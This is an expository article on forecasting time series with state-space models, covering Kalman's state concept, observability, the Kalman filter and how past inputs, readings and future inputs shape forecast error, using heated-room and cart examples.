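# Time series as outputs of systems with hidden states and external inputs, and what this means for forecasting

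## Background: systems with states, inputs and outputs

A time series is a sequence of measurements of a quantity taken at successive moments, such as the hourly temperature of a room or the monthly number of road casualties in a country. Forecasting it means estimating its later values from what is known now. A common approach is to look for patterns in the series itself and extend them. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, instead treats the measurements as the observable product of a system whose internal condition changes partly by itself and partly in response to outside influences.

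### A heated room

Suppose a room has a heater and a thermometer, and someone records the thermometer reading every hour. The readings are the *output*, written y, which is the series to forecast. The heat from the heater is an *input*, written u, which is a variable that acts on the room from outside. Such a variable is called a covariate in forecasting software and an intervention in some papers. The input affects the output through the *state*, written x, which is the actual thermal condition of the room.

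The control theorist Rudolf Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described the state as the minimal information about a system's history that "suffices to predict the effect of the past upon the future". His model case was Newtonian mechanics, where the state is the positions and momenta of a set of particles and the inputs are the forces on them. The present state, together with the present and future forces, determines all later motion, regardless of how the particles reached that state. Frazzoli's *State-space Models* (2011), a set of MIT lecture slides, defines the state at one time as the information that, together with the input from then until a later time, uniquely determines the output at that later time. A forecaster who knows the state perfectly therefore still lacks the future inputs needed to determine the output.

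Air temperature alone is sometimes nearly enough to describe a room's state, but a room with heavy brick walls takes two numbers, the air temperature and the wall temperature. In one such room, each hour's new air temperature is 0.5 times the old one, plus 0.4 times the wall temperature, plus the heat supplied, all in degrees above a constant outdoor temperature. If two rooms like this both have air at 20 and get 5 degrees of heating, but the walls are at 20 in the first and 10 in the second, then an hour later the air is at 23 in the first and 19 in the second because of the difference in wall temperature.

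For a linear system, one in which the effects of different causes simply add up, the whole picture fits into two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how strongly each input affects it, and C how the measurements depend on it. The two remaining terms are random. *Process noise*, w, covers unrecorded disturbances to the state, such as a draught or an open door. *Measurement noise*, v, is the error of the instrument. A draught leaves the room a little cooler for some hours, whereas a misread thermometer affects only one reading.

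Noise also makes the definition of the state slightly less strict. Because future disturbances are random, the state and the future inputs determine only the probability of each possible future output. Knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction.

Authors differ on how to index inputs. Here u(t) is the heat delivered during the hour that begins at t, so it acts between t and t+1. The reading y(t) therefore reflects inputs up to u(t−1), and for a forecast made at time t (the *forecast origin*) the first future input is u(t). *SLiDE* (Pütz, Glavas and colleagues, 2026), a recent forecasting model built on the same framework, attaches the label t+1 to the input that carries the state from t to t+1. The two conventions are equivalent, but a reader who mixes them will be off by one step in deciding which inputs count as known. Textbooks also often add a term D u(t) to the second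 equation, for inputs that reach the output without delay. The room model doesn't need this term, given hourly readings and the timing rule above.

The running example is the simplest room that still has every ingredient:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C, so x is both the room's temperature and its excess over the outdoor temperature. Each hour the room keeps 80 per cent of that excess and gains whatever the heater adds. The heating has mean 5 and variance 4, so it is typically about 2 degrees from its mean, and each hour's value is independent of the others. The heating does not depend on the room's temperature. A thermostat would create that dependence and complicate matters considerably. Both noises have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent over time.

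If x starts at 20, with no noise and the heating held at 5, the temperature after one hour is 0.8 × 20 + 5 = 21. After two hours it is 0.8 × 21 + 5 = 21.8, and after three it is 22.44. It keeps rising towards 25, the only temperature at which the fifth lost each hour equals the 5 degrees supplied. The distance from 25 is multiplied by 0.8 each hour, so it falls from 5 to 4, 3.2 and 2.56, and is about half a degree after ten hours.

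Of the 21 degrees, 16 are left over from the starting temperature and would be there with the heater off (the *free response*), and 5 come from heating after the start (the *forced response*). Frazzoli shows that for any linear system one can compute the two responses separately and add them.

With the randomness restored, suppose the heater delivers 7 in the first hour, a draught takes away 0.5, and the thermometer reads 0.8 too high. The room goes from 20 to 22.5 and the reading is 23.3. Someone with only the log of readings cannot tell from that number alone how much of the rise was heating and how much was instrument error. Over a long run, the temperature varies around 25 with a variance V that stays the same from hour to hour, so V = 0.64 V + 4 + 1. This gives a V of about 13.9, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 degrees. The heater accounts for four-fifths of that variance.

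### Where the idea came from

Raginsky, in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, traces mathematical control theory to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on steam-engine governors. By the 1930s and 1940s, before engineers adopted state models, the standard tool was the transfer function, a ratio of polynomials that gives a system's output for any input without describing what happens inside the system.

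*From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (Singpurwalla, Polson and Soyer, 2017) describes how the theory of prediction developed in the same period. In 1939 Andrey Kolmogorov asked which weighted sum of the last n values of a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change over time, comes closest in mean squared error to a value some steps ahead. Around 1942 Norbert Wiener worked on a continuous-time version for the American war effort, to work out where to aim an anti-aircraft gun at a dodging plane. He split the observed record into a signal and unrelated noise, and looked for the best linear operation on the past record. Finding it means solving an integral equation, which is notoriously difficult.

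The dodging pilot's control movements are an input in the sense above, but the gunner can't observe them, so Wiener's theory treats them as part of the random behaviour of the signal. The Wiener–Kolmogorov forecaster uses only the past record and its correlations.

In 1950 Bode and Shannon, and then Zadeh and Ragazzini, simplified the problem by treating the signal as the output of a device, the shaping filter, driven by a stream of independent random impulses. Singpurwalla and colleagues regard this as the birth of state-space models and complain that statisticians have largely overlooked it. The decisive step was Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). Its method, now called the Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it as each measurement arrives, so past measurements need not be stored. Others had come close, including Peter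 Swerling, who published a recursive method for satellite orbits in 1958 and later claimed priority.

The state-space approach also avoided limits that Raginsky lists for the older approach, which was built for one input and one output and was hard to apply to systems that change over time. Its success was partly luck. According to the textbook chapter *State Space Models* (2020), Kalman presented his paper at NASA's Ames Research Center in the autumn of 1960, and the audience at first had great trouble following it. By early 1961, the NASA engineers had shown that the method could navigate a spacecraft from on-board optical measurements, and the Apollo programme made it famous. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of the century since 1926, ranks Kalman first among control scholars.

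In statistics, a separate line of work began in 1927, when Udny Yule modelled a series as the accumulated effect of independent random shocks, which leads to equations where each value depends on earlier ones. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins turned this into a practical forecasting method in 1970 with the ARIMA family of models, which combine past values with past shocks after differencing away trends and seasons. Hirotugu Akaike's *Stochastic theory of minimal realization* (1974) joined the two traditions by showing that the space spanned by the predictors of a randomly driven linear system can be used as its state space. In other words, the smallest set of numbers that determines every forecast of the series, at every horizon, is a state.

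This definition is attractive for forecasting because the state contains exactly the information the forecasts require. But as *Minimal Dimension Realization for Stochastic Discrete Time Systems* points out, the input in Akaike's model is the *innovation* of the series, the part of each new value that the past did not predict. It is an input only in a formal sense, since nobody sets it or can look it up in advance.

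Measured inputs returned with structural time series models. Andrew Harvey's *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter* builds models from unobserved components with a direct meaning, such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, to which one can add explanatory variables. Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, gives an example from his work with Harvey on British drivers killed or seriously injured between 1969 and 1984. Their model has a trend, a seasonal pattern, a regression part for influences such as petrol prices, and a separate term for another input, the seat-belt law of February 1983, when the series drops suddenly. A forecaster at the end of 1982 could not have predicted that drop from the casualty figures alone, although the law was already public knowledge.

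Durbin calls the Box–Jenkins method a "black box" because it chooses a model from the data without regard to the underlying structure, and he strongly favours the state-space approach. He was one of that approach's main advocates, so his judgement warrants some caution. He also says that ARIMA models are special cases of state-space models, so the disagreement is more about how to choose a model than about what the mathematics allows.

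### Inside and outside descriptions

The heated room can do without its state altogether, at least on paper. Leave the noise out and substitute the first equation into itself again and again, and the temperature becomes a weighted sum of all past heating:

y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.8 u(t−2) + 0.64 u(t−3) + …

This is the input-output description, which a transfer function encodes. Heat from a full day ago has a weight below one per cent. The state description replaces the whole list with a single number, today's temperature.

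The two descriptions are equivalent here, but Kalman devoted his 1963 paper to cases where they are not. The usual input-output formula, for example, assumes the system is at rest when the record begins. Applied to the room from the forecast origin onwards, with heating at 5, it gives 5 and 9 degrees for the first two hours instead of the true 21 and 21.8, because it leaves out the effect of the starting temperature. Forecasters almost never deal with a system at rest, so this error matters in practice.

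A description of a system by its inputs and outputs can also miss parts of the system entirely. Kalman's example is an electrical network with an inductor and a capacitor, matched so that, starting from rest, the current follows the voltage as it would through a plain resistor. The network still has two state variables. In suitable coordinates, the first responds to the voltage but never affects the current, while the second affects the current but does not respond to the voltage. Kalman's main theorem shows that, in general, the response to inputs identifies only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and that can be observed in the outputs. Someone forecasting the current can ignore the first variable but not the second, because its present value affects future readings and cannot be worked out from a record of the voltages.

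The same outputs can be described with different hidden states. Rescaling the state or mixing its components leaves every output unchanged, as long as A, B and C change to match. A forecaster can therefore use any of these states and does not need to find the physically true one.

With the noise back in, eliminating the state from the running example gives

y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + u(t) + w(t) + v(t+1) − 0.8 v(t)

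Every term is now a reading, an input or noise. The last reading replaces the state, but imperfectly, because it includes the old thermometer error v(t). Earlier readings and earlier heating might help to remove that error, or they might be redundant because the effect of past heating is already in the temperature.

Most forecasting methods use only the past values of the series. Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*, criticise this as an implicit assumption of "self-stimulation", meaning that nothing outside the system affects it. The model of Pütz and colleagues instead estimates the state from past outputs and inputs, then uses future inputs, or forecasts of them, to carry the state forward.

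Whether a forecaster needs past outputs or past inputs depends on the system. If the thermometer in the heated room were perfect, the latest reading would be the state, and a log of past heating would add nothing to it. If the system were a pure delay, such as a pipe that delivers whatever someone put in three hours ago, the last three hourly inputs would be the state and would determine the next three outputs exactly. Past outputs would be no help in forecasting if the inputs were independent over time. In both cases, outputs further ahead depend on inputs that have not happened yet.

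## How past data determine the present state

A perfect thermometer shows the state of the simple room directly, and in the delay pipe the state is just the last three entries of the input log. In most systems, the state cannot be read directly. In the room with brick walls, for instance, no thermometer measures the wall's temperature. A forecaster has to infer variables like this from the recorded readings and inputs.

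### A cart on a track

Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track without friction. Its state is its position p and its velocity v, and the input u is a push, which changes the velocity:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

Someone measures a cart's position once a second, without error, but does not measure its velocity. The first reading is 10 and the second is 13, and just before the second reading a push adds 2 to the cart's velocity. The cart moved 3 units in one second, so its velocity at the first reading was 3. The push raised it to 5, so the next position is 13 + 5 = 18. A forecaster with the same positions but no record of the push would assume the velocity is still 3 and forecast 16.

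Adding more past positions would not close this gap. The push changes the velocity, but the new velocity first affects the position one second later, which is the value to be forecast. The readings up to the forecast origin are therefore the same with or without the push. In the heated room, by contrast, each hour's heating already affects the reading at the end of that hour, so a log of past heating added nothing to a perfect thermometer. In the push example, a log of past pushes is necessary even with perfect position readings.

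Eliminating the velocity from the two equations gives a forecasting rule that uses only recorded quantities:

y(t+1) = 2 y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1)

With the numbers above, this is 26 − 10 + 2 = 18.

If the data are speedometer readings instead of position readings, no record of velocities and pushes, however long, can determine a cart's position. Two carts that start at positions 10 and 1,000 with the same velocity and get the same pushes will always have identical speedometer readings. Adding a single position reading would be enough to determine a cart's position, since the speedometer log then gives every later position.

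### The rank test

Kalman introduced observability, the property that separates these two cases, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. Willems (2008), in *Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory*, calls a system observable if its state can be deduced from its equations and the whole record of its inputs and outputs. In a linear system, the test for observability does not involve the inputs, because a forecaster who knows the past inputs can compute their effect on each reading and subtract it.

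Subtracting the effect of the inputs from the readings leaves the effect of the starting state, x(0). The first adjusted reading is C x(0), the second is CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. Each gives a linear equation in the unknown state. If the state has n components, the forecaster needs n independent equations to determine it. These exist when the matrix formed by stacking the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

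For the cart, n is 2. When the instrument measures position, C is [1 0]. CA is [1 1], because the next position is the old position plus the velocity. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is observable. When the instrument measures velocity, C and CA are both [0 1], as is every further row, so the rank is 1 and the cart is not observable.

The brick-walled room also passes the test. Its coefficients of 0.5 for the air and 0.4 for the wall give the rows [1 0] and [0.5 0.4]. If the air goes from 20 to 23 degrees with 5 degrees of heating, the wall must have been at (23 − 10 − 5) / 0.4 = 20 degrees. If the air goes to 19 instead, the wall must have been at 10.

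The test can stop after n rows because, as Kalman shows, once one row is a combination of the earlier ones, so are all the later ones. This sets a minimum length for the *look-back window*, the stretch of past data that a forecasting model uses. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that in an observable system without noise, the last n outputs and the n most recent inputs determine the next output exactly. For the cart, this means two positions and two pushes, although the latest push has a weight of zero because it acts too late to affect the next position.

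A window of n readings is enough only if the readings are exact. If each position reading has an independent error with variance 1, the rule above doubles one error and subtracts another, so its forecast of the cart's next position has an error variance of 4 + 1 = 5. If there are no disturbances other than the known pushes, subtracting their effect leaves positions that lie on a straight line over time, and fitting a line to ten readings reduces the variance to about 0.47.

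The test also gives only a yes or no answer. If the wall's influence on the air were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the room would still pass, but reading errors with variance 1 would put the wall estimate off by more than 100 degrees. This matters less for forecasting the air temperature, because the forecast multiplies the wall estimate by the same 0.01.

Whether past readings determine the state can also depend on how often they are taken. Kalman worked out when sampling at fixed intervals destroys controllability, the counterpart of observability for inputs, and his duality principle extends such results to observability. Observability can be lost when a regular oscillation is sampled once every full or half cycle. Someone who measures a daily temperature cycle only at noon gets the same number every day and cannot tell from it how warm the evenings are. This does not matter if the task is only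 to forecast the noon readings.

### What a forecaster can leave out

This is true more generally, and Kalman's decomposition of a linear system makes it precise. A part of the state is *controllable* if the inputs can move it to any value. Kalman's 1963 paper proves that one can always choose coordinates in which each state variable is either controllable or out of reach of the inputs, and either observable or invisible in the outputs. This sorts the variables into four groups, and the number in each group does not depend on the coordinates. A house with one heated room and one thermometer can supply an example of each:

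| Group | Example | Part of the output's response to heating? | Needed to forecast the thermometer reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable and observable | Room temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Controllable, not observable | Temperature inside a small cupboard that the room warms | No | No |
| Observable, not controllable | A constant bias in the thermometer | No | Yes |
| Neither | Temperature of a detached shed | No | No |

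A system's response to inputs identifies only the first group in this table. One of Kalman's examples has four state variables, two inputs and one output, and its coefficients don't visibly separate the variables into groups. In suitable coordinates, each group contains exactly one variable, so the response to inputs is the same as that of a system with a single state variable.

The unobservable groups do not matter for forecasting the same output. Two states that differ only in the cupboard temperature produce the same thermometer readings under every possible future heating schedule. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues, 2018) restricts its theory of forecasting to observable systems for this reason. The cupboard temperature would matter for forecasting the temperature of what is inside the cupboard.

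The thermometer's bias matters, but the forecaster can calculate it from past readings. Suppose the bias is 2, the room is at 20 and the heater supplies 5. The thermometer shows 22, and an hour later, with the room at 21, it shows 23. Without bias, a room at 22 with the same heating would reach 0.8 × 22 + 5 = 22.6. The difference of 0.4 is a fifth of the bias, because the room loses a fifth of its heat each hour while the bias stays constant. Two readings and one input are therefore enough to solve for the bias. Trends and seasonal patterns in models like Harvey's can also be estimated only from past outputs, since no recorded input affects them.

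Gilbert's *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963) describes the observable but uncontrollable part of a system as a disturbance added to the output that the inputs control. Gilbert also warns against neglecting the variables that drop out of the input-output description. If one of them grows large, couplings that the linear model omits may become important, or something may break. A boiler's unmeasured pressure has no effect on the room until the safety valve opens, and a forecaster relying only on the linear model would have no warning.

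Another of Gilbert's examples consists of two parallel systems with identical dynamics. The inputs cannot steer them independently, and he notes that each such conclusion has a counterpart for observability. For example, if a model explains a series as the sum of two components that are each multiplied by 0.8 at each step, the rows of the observability test are [1 1] and [0.8 0.8], so no amount of data can separate the components. The forecast needs only their sum, which is observable, but the data cannot support an interpretation of the individual components. If one component were multiplied by 0.5 instead, the rows would be independent and the data could separate the two.

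### Predict, compare, correct

One way to obtain the present state is to solve for the starting state and calculate forward from it. Kalman proposed a more practical method, in which the forecaster simulates the system, compares the simulated output with each actual reading, and uses the difference to correct the simulation. Kalman derived it for systems without inputs, but the same argument holds when the forecaster feeds the known inputs into the simulation.

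For the cart, the fastest correction adds twice the miss to the next position and once the miss to the next velocity. Suppose the copy starts with a poor guess of position 0 and velocity 0. The first reading is 10, so the miss is 10. After the push of 2, the copy's new position is 0 + 0 + 20 = 20 and its new velocity is 0 + 2 + 10 = 12, both far from the true 13 and 5. The next reading is 13, so the miss is −7. The copy's position becomes 20 + 12 − 14 = 18 and its velocity becomes 12 − 7 = 5 plus the latest push, and both are correct. Two readings have removed all of the initial error. Kalman proved that no other scheme of this kind always removes the error as quickly.

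When readings are noisy, such large corrections are a mistake because they add twice the instrument error to the estimate. The Kalman filter keeps the same structure but sets the size of the correction from the amounts of noise. Kozdoba and colleagues write out its steps, and the heated room needs only the simplest version. The filter carries two numbers from hour to hour, an estimate of the temperature and the variance P of that estimate's error.

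The predicted temperature is 0.8 times the old estimate plus the heating. Its error has variance M = 0.64 P + 1, where 0.64 is 0.8 squared and the 1 comes from draughts and other unrecorded disturbances.

*Compare.* The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation. (Its properties tell a forecaster a lot about how good a forecast can be, and the filter can also be rewritten with the innovation as its only random input.)

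The correction step adds a fraction K of the innovation to the prediction. The error of the corrected estimate has variance (1 − K)² M + K², where M is the variance of the prediction's error and the K² term comes from the thermometer's error variance of 1. This variance is smallest when K = M / (M + 1), and its minimum is also M / (M + 1).

Suppose the forecaster initially knows only that the room averages 25 degrees, with a variance of 13.9. The first reading is 21. K is 13.9 / 14.9 = 0.93, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading, to 21.3, and its error variance is 0.93. The heater then supplies 7 degrees. The prediction for the next hour is 0.8 × 21.3 + 7 = 24.0, with a variance of 0.64 × 0.93 + 1 = 1.6. The thermometer shows 23, so the innovation is −1. K is now 1.6 / 2.6, or 0.61, and the corrected estimate is 23.4, between the prediction and the reading.

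Without the heating log, the forecaster would have to use the average heating of 5 and treat the variation around that average, which has variance 4, as another unrecorded disturbance. The prediction would be 22.0 with a variance of 0.64 × 0.93 + 5 = 5.6. K would be 0.85, and the estimate would be 22.9. Because the prediction is much less accurate, the estimate depends more on the thermometer reading and includes more of its error.

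The error variance soon stops changing. With the heating log, it falls from 0.93 to 0.61 and then settles at 0.58. Requiring P to be the same before and after an update gives this final value directly, since 0.64 P² + 1.36 P − 1 = 0 yields P ≈ 0.58. Without the log, the equation is 0.64 P² + 5.36 P − 5 = 0, and P ≈ 0.85. As Kozdoba and colleagues point out, these variances do not depend on the readings. A building manager who knows the equations and the noise levels could therefore calculate how much a heating log would improve the temperature estimate before buying the equipment to keep one.

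The Kalman filter is the best linear method for estimating the present state from past data, and if the noise has a normal distribution, no method does better. This assumes that the system is linear and that A, B, C and the noise variances are known, which are large assumptions. Nonlinear systems need other methods of reconstructing the state.

### How far back the data matter

At the end of the previous section's room example, it was unclear whether older readings and older heating help once the latest reading is in hand. The filter settles this. Write the steady state of the filter as one equation for the prediction, x̂(t+1), made from data up to time t and the heating u(t):

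x̂(t+1) = 0.34 x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.46 y(t)

Repeatedly replacing x̂(t) with the same formula one step earlier turns the estimate into a weighted sum of the recorded readings and heating. Going back in time, the weights are 0.46, 0.16, 0.05, ... for the readings and 1, 0.34, 0.11, ... for the heating. Both records contribute because the thermometer's error is large enough that older data help to average it out.

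Each step further back multiplies the weights by 0.34, so a short window gives nearly the full estimate. A four-hour window leaves out only 0.34⁴, about 1.3 per cent, of the estimate from four hours earlier. For a room around 25 degrees, that is about a third of a degree, and with an eight-hour window it is less than a hundredth. In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the error from using only the last L inputs and outputs shrinks geometrically as L grows. They also note that the windowed version behaves almost like the filter but needs more parameters and memory. Their main result is that a simple two-layer linear model, trained only to predict outputs from such windows, learns the Kalman filter's state estimates in its middle layer, up to a change of coordinates.

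Without the heating log, the factor is 0.12 instead of 0.34, and the readings have weights 0.68, 0.08 and 0.01. Recording inputs therefore makes older outputs more useful. If an unknown amount of heat has entered the room since a reading three hours ago, that reading is little help in estimating the present state. The log lets the forecaster account for the added heat and use the old reading.

The rapid decline of the weights depends on random disturbances to the state. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that in an observable system without inputs, where disturbances reach every part of the state, the weights on old readings shrink exponentially, even if the system itself is unstable. Their counterexample without disturbances is a constant quantity measured with error. The best estimate is essentially the average of all the readings, so each has the same weight, and any fixed window discards useful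 data. The cart with known pushes and no other disturbances is a similar case, which is why ten readings were so much better than two. If the cart were on a bumpy track, further old readings would eventually add almost nothing.

Kozdoba and colleagues simulated a system with one component that is multiplied by 0.999 at each step and another that is multiplied by 0.5, with both noise variances set to 0.5. A forecast from the last two readings had a considerably smaller error than repeating the last value, though not as small as the filter's. When the disturbances to the state were smaller, the forecast needed a longer window to match the filter's error.

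When each value of a series is a fixed combination of the previous p values, those p values are a state, and the forecaster can read it directly from the record. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, start from this case and add noise to both the state and the readings, so that the last p readings no longer determine the state. They then prove that part of a forecasting network called Spacetime can reproduce the steady-state Kalman predictor as closely as desired. The proof does not establish that training would find the necessary weights, and the setting has no external inputs.

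### When the input record is enough

The weights of the filter fade with age, and so does the effect of the room's starting temperature, though more slowly. After h hours, only 0.8 to the power h of any initial difference remains. Two rooms that start at 30 and 10 degrees and get the same heating differ by 2.1 degrees after ten hours, and by about a tenth of a degree after a day. Someone with no thermometer but a complete log of the last day's heating can therefore add up the contributions to get the present temperature, apart from the effect of draughts.

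The draughts matter because their accumulated effect has a variance of 1 / (1 − 0.64), about 2.8, which no input log can reduce. The table gives the steady error variance of the present temperature estimate for an input log and for the other kinds of record. It covers the thermometer used so far and a much worse one with an error variance of 25.

| Record available | Good thermometer (variance 1) | Poor thermometer (variance 25) |
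|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run average | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Past heating | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Past readings | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Past heating and past readings | 0.58 | 2.2 |

The readings are much more useful than the heating log with the good thermometer, but with the poor one, the log alone gives a better estimate of the temperature than any number of readings. If there were no draughts, the log alone would eventually determine the temperature exactly.

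How long the input log must be depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. In the room, that effect falls below 1 per cent after 21 hours. If the room kept 99 per cent of its excess heat each hour instead of 80, this would take 459 hours. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* gives a general bound for systems without noise in which every mode, or independent component of the motion, shrinks by at least a fraction 1/L per step. L is 5 for the room and 100 for its better-insulated version. The window of inputs only needs a length proportional to L, times a logarithmic factor for the length of the series and the accuracy wanted. This length does not depend on the number of state variables, whereas the exact rule with n outputs and n inputs needs more data as the state grows. A building with a hundred quickly cooling rooms may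 therefore need a shorter input window than such an exact rule would suggest. A system with few variables and slow dynamics is better forecast from its recent outputs.

No record of pushes, however long, is enough to determine the cart's present state. Without friction, an error in the assumed starting position never fades, and an error in the starting velocity makes the position error grow over time. If the assumed velocity is off by 0.1 units per second, the position computed from a perfect log of pushes is off by 10 units after 100 seconds. With that log, two exact position readings at different later times would remove both errors.

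## What a forecast depends on at short and long horizons

After estimating the present state, a forecaster projects it forward to the time of interest. How useful the estimate is depends on the *horizon* h, the number of steps from the forecast origin to that time. In the heated room, the present temperature explains most of the variation in the temperature an hour from now but almost none of it ten hours from now.

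### The forecast formula

The state equation gives x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t). One step later the same equation gives x(t+2) in terms of x(t+1), and substituting the first into the second yields

x(t+2) = A² x(t) + A B u(t) + B u(t+1) + A w(t) + w(t+1)

Every further step multiplies all of this by A again and adds one new input and one new disturbance. After h steps, the output is

y(t+h) = C Aʰ x(t) + Σ C Aʰ⁻¹⁻ʲ B u(t+j) + Σ C Aʰ⁻¹⁻ʲ w(t+j) + v(t+h)

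where both sums run from j = 0 to j = h−1. The term with x(t) is the free response, and the sum over the inputs is the forced response. The rest is noise, for which the best guess is zero.

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and its heater is on a timer that will add 8 degrees in each of the next two hours and none in the third. The free response is 16, 12.8 and 10.24 degrees. The forced response is 8, then 0.8 × 8 + 8 = 14.4, then 0.64 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0 = 11.52. Adding the two gives forecasts of 24, 27.2 and 21.76 degrees.

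A forecaster who can't see the timer has to replace each future input with its expected value, here the average heating of 5. The forecasts for one, two and three hours ahead are 21, 21.8 and 22.44. The two-hour forecast is more than 5 degrees too low, even though the forecaster knew the present temperature exactly. The three-hour forecast happens to be close, because the heater's two strong hours and its idle hour nearly cancel.

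### Where the variance comes from

In the running example, the present temperature, the future heating and the future draughts are independent of one another, so their contributions to the variance of the temperature h steps ahead add up. The present temperature contributes 0.64ʰ × 13.9, where 13.9 is the room's long-run variance and 0.64 is the square of 0.8. The heating contributes 4 × (1 + 0.64 + … + 0.64ʰ⁻¹), and the draughts contribute the same sum without the factor of 4.

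The table gives each contribution as a share of the total. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the forecast error, in degrees, for a forecaster who knows only the present temperature, only the future heating, or both.

| Hours ahead | Share: present temperature | Share: future heating | Share: draughts | Error, temperature known | Error, heating known | Error, both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
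| 1 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 11% | 71% | 18% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1% | 79% | 20% | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

From the second hour on, knowing the heating schedule reduces forecast error more than reading the thermometer does. Ten hours ahead, a forecaster who knows only the present temperature has a typical error of 3.7 degrees, the same as one who always forecasts 25 degrees. The errors in the table are for the room's actual temperature. Forecasts of the thermometer reading have an additional error variance of 1 at every horizon, which no information available beforehand can reduce.

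The table assumes that the forecaster knows the present temperature exactly. If the forecaster keeps a heating log and uses the Kalman filter's estimate instead, that estimate has an error variance of 0.58. This adds 0.64ʰ × 0.58 to the error variance of a forecast h hours ahead, which is 0.37 after one hour and 0.06 after five. The unknown heating and the draughts contribute 5 after one hour, so a perfect thermometer would remove only about 7 per cent of the error variance even at the shortest horizon.

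### Slow and unstable systems

Other systems forget their state faster or more slowly than the room, and the horizon at which the inputs take over moves accordingly. The next table varies A and keeps the variance of the heating at four times that of the draughts. Only this ratio affects the shares. (A room that kept 99 per cent of its heat would settle at 500 degrees with the old heater, so it needs a weaker one.)

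| Fraction kept per step (A) | Share of present state, h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 10 | First horizon at which future inputs explain more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% | 1% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% | 36% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 82% | 41 |

Whether a system is slow depends on the interval between measurements. If we read the running example's thermometer every 15 minutes, A is about 0.95, and the same two hours span eight steps. A forecasting method's excellent one-step-ahead score may therefore be due to frequent sampling.

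The cart on the track has no friction, so its free response never fades. Its position h seconds ahead is p(t) + h v(t), plus the effect of the pushes. The push at t+j has weight h−1−j, because it changes the velocity, which then moves the cart for the remaining h−1−j seconds. If the forecaster can't foresee the pushes and they have variance 1, the error variance of the position forecast is 0 after one second, 1 after two, 30 after five and 285 after ten. We can't express this as a share of the variance, as in the tables above, because the cart's position has no long-run variance. The forecast needs the present state at every horizon, even though its error grows as the horizon lengthens.

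In an unstable system, A is greater than 1 and deviations grow. Suppose cases early in an epidemic grow by 20 per cent a day and travellers bring in more. A traveller who arrives today accounts for 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, cases in ten days, whereas one who arrives on the last day accounts for one. In the room, early inputs matter less than late ones, and only 13 per cent of the heat from the first of ten hours is left at the end. When forecasting a growing system, the most important future inputs are those of the next few steps. Errors in the current state also grow, so a miscount of 10 cases today becomes an error of 62 after ten days.

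In an unstable system, errors in the estimate of the present state grow with the horizon. With the room's noise levels and A at 1.2, the Kalman filter's error variance settles at 0.66. In a forecast ten steps ahead, this estimation error accounts for about 6 per cent of the total error variance, the disturbances for 19 per cent and the unknown inputs for 75 per cent. The shares are almost the same at five steps and stay the same beyond ten, because errors from every source grow at the same rate. In the stable room, the share from estimation error falls from 7 per cent after one hour to well under 0.1 per cent after ten.

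### Delays give advance notice

So far, each input has acted on the state immediately. Suppose instead that a boiler in another building heats the room, and its hot water takes three extra hours to arrive. The heat that will enter the room during the next three hours has already left the boiler, so a forecaster can find it from a log of the boiler's past output. More generally, with a delay of d steps, only past inputs affect the next d outputs, and the first unknown input, u(t), first affects the output at step d+1.

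The table compares the error variance of the temperature forecast in the two rooms. The forecaster knows the present temperature exactly but knows only the average of the future heating.

| Hours ahead | No delay | Three-hour delay, with a log of past heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 13.4 |

For the first three hours, the heating log gives forecasts for the delayed room as accurate as a perfect forecast of the heating would give for the room without a delay, and then the error jumps. The delayed room has four state variables, its temperature and the three amounts of heat still in the pipe, and the thermometer measures only the temperature. Someone with only a thermometer record gets the errors in the middle column even if the delay exists, because heat still in the pipe has not yet affected the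 readings.

A river basin is the land that drains to one point on a river, and its concentration time is roughly how long water takes to get there from the farthest edge. Yang (2014), in *Attribution of hydrologic forecast uncertainty*, points out that for lead times shorter than the concentration time, all the flow at that point comes from water already in the basin. Snow delays water much longer, so precipitation that falls on a mountain in January may reach the river in May. Forecasters in the western United States have used the spring snowpack to predict summer flow for well over half a century.

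### River forecasts with half the information removed

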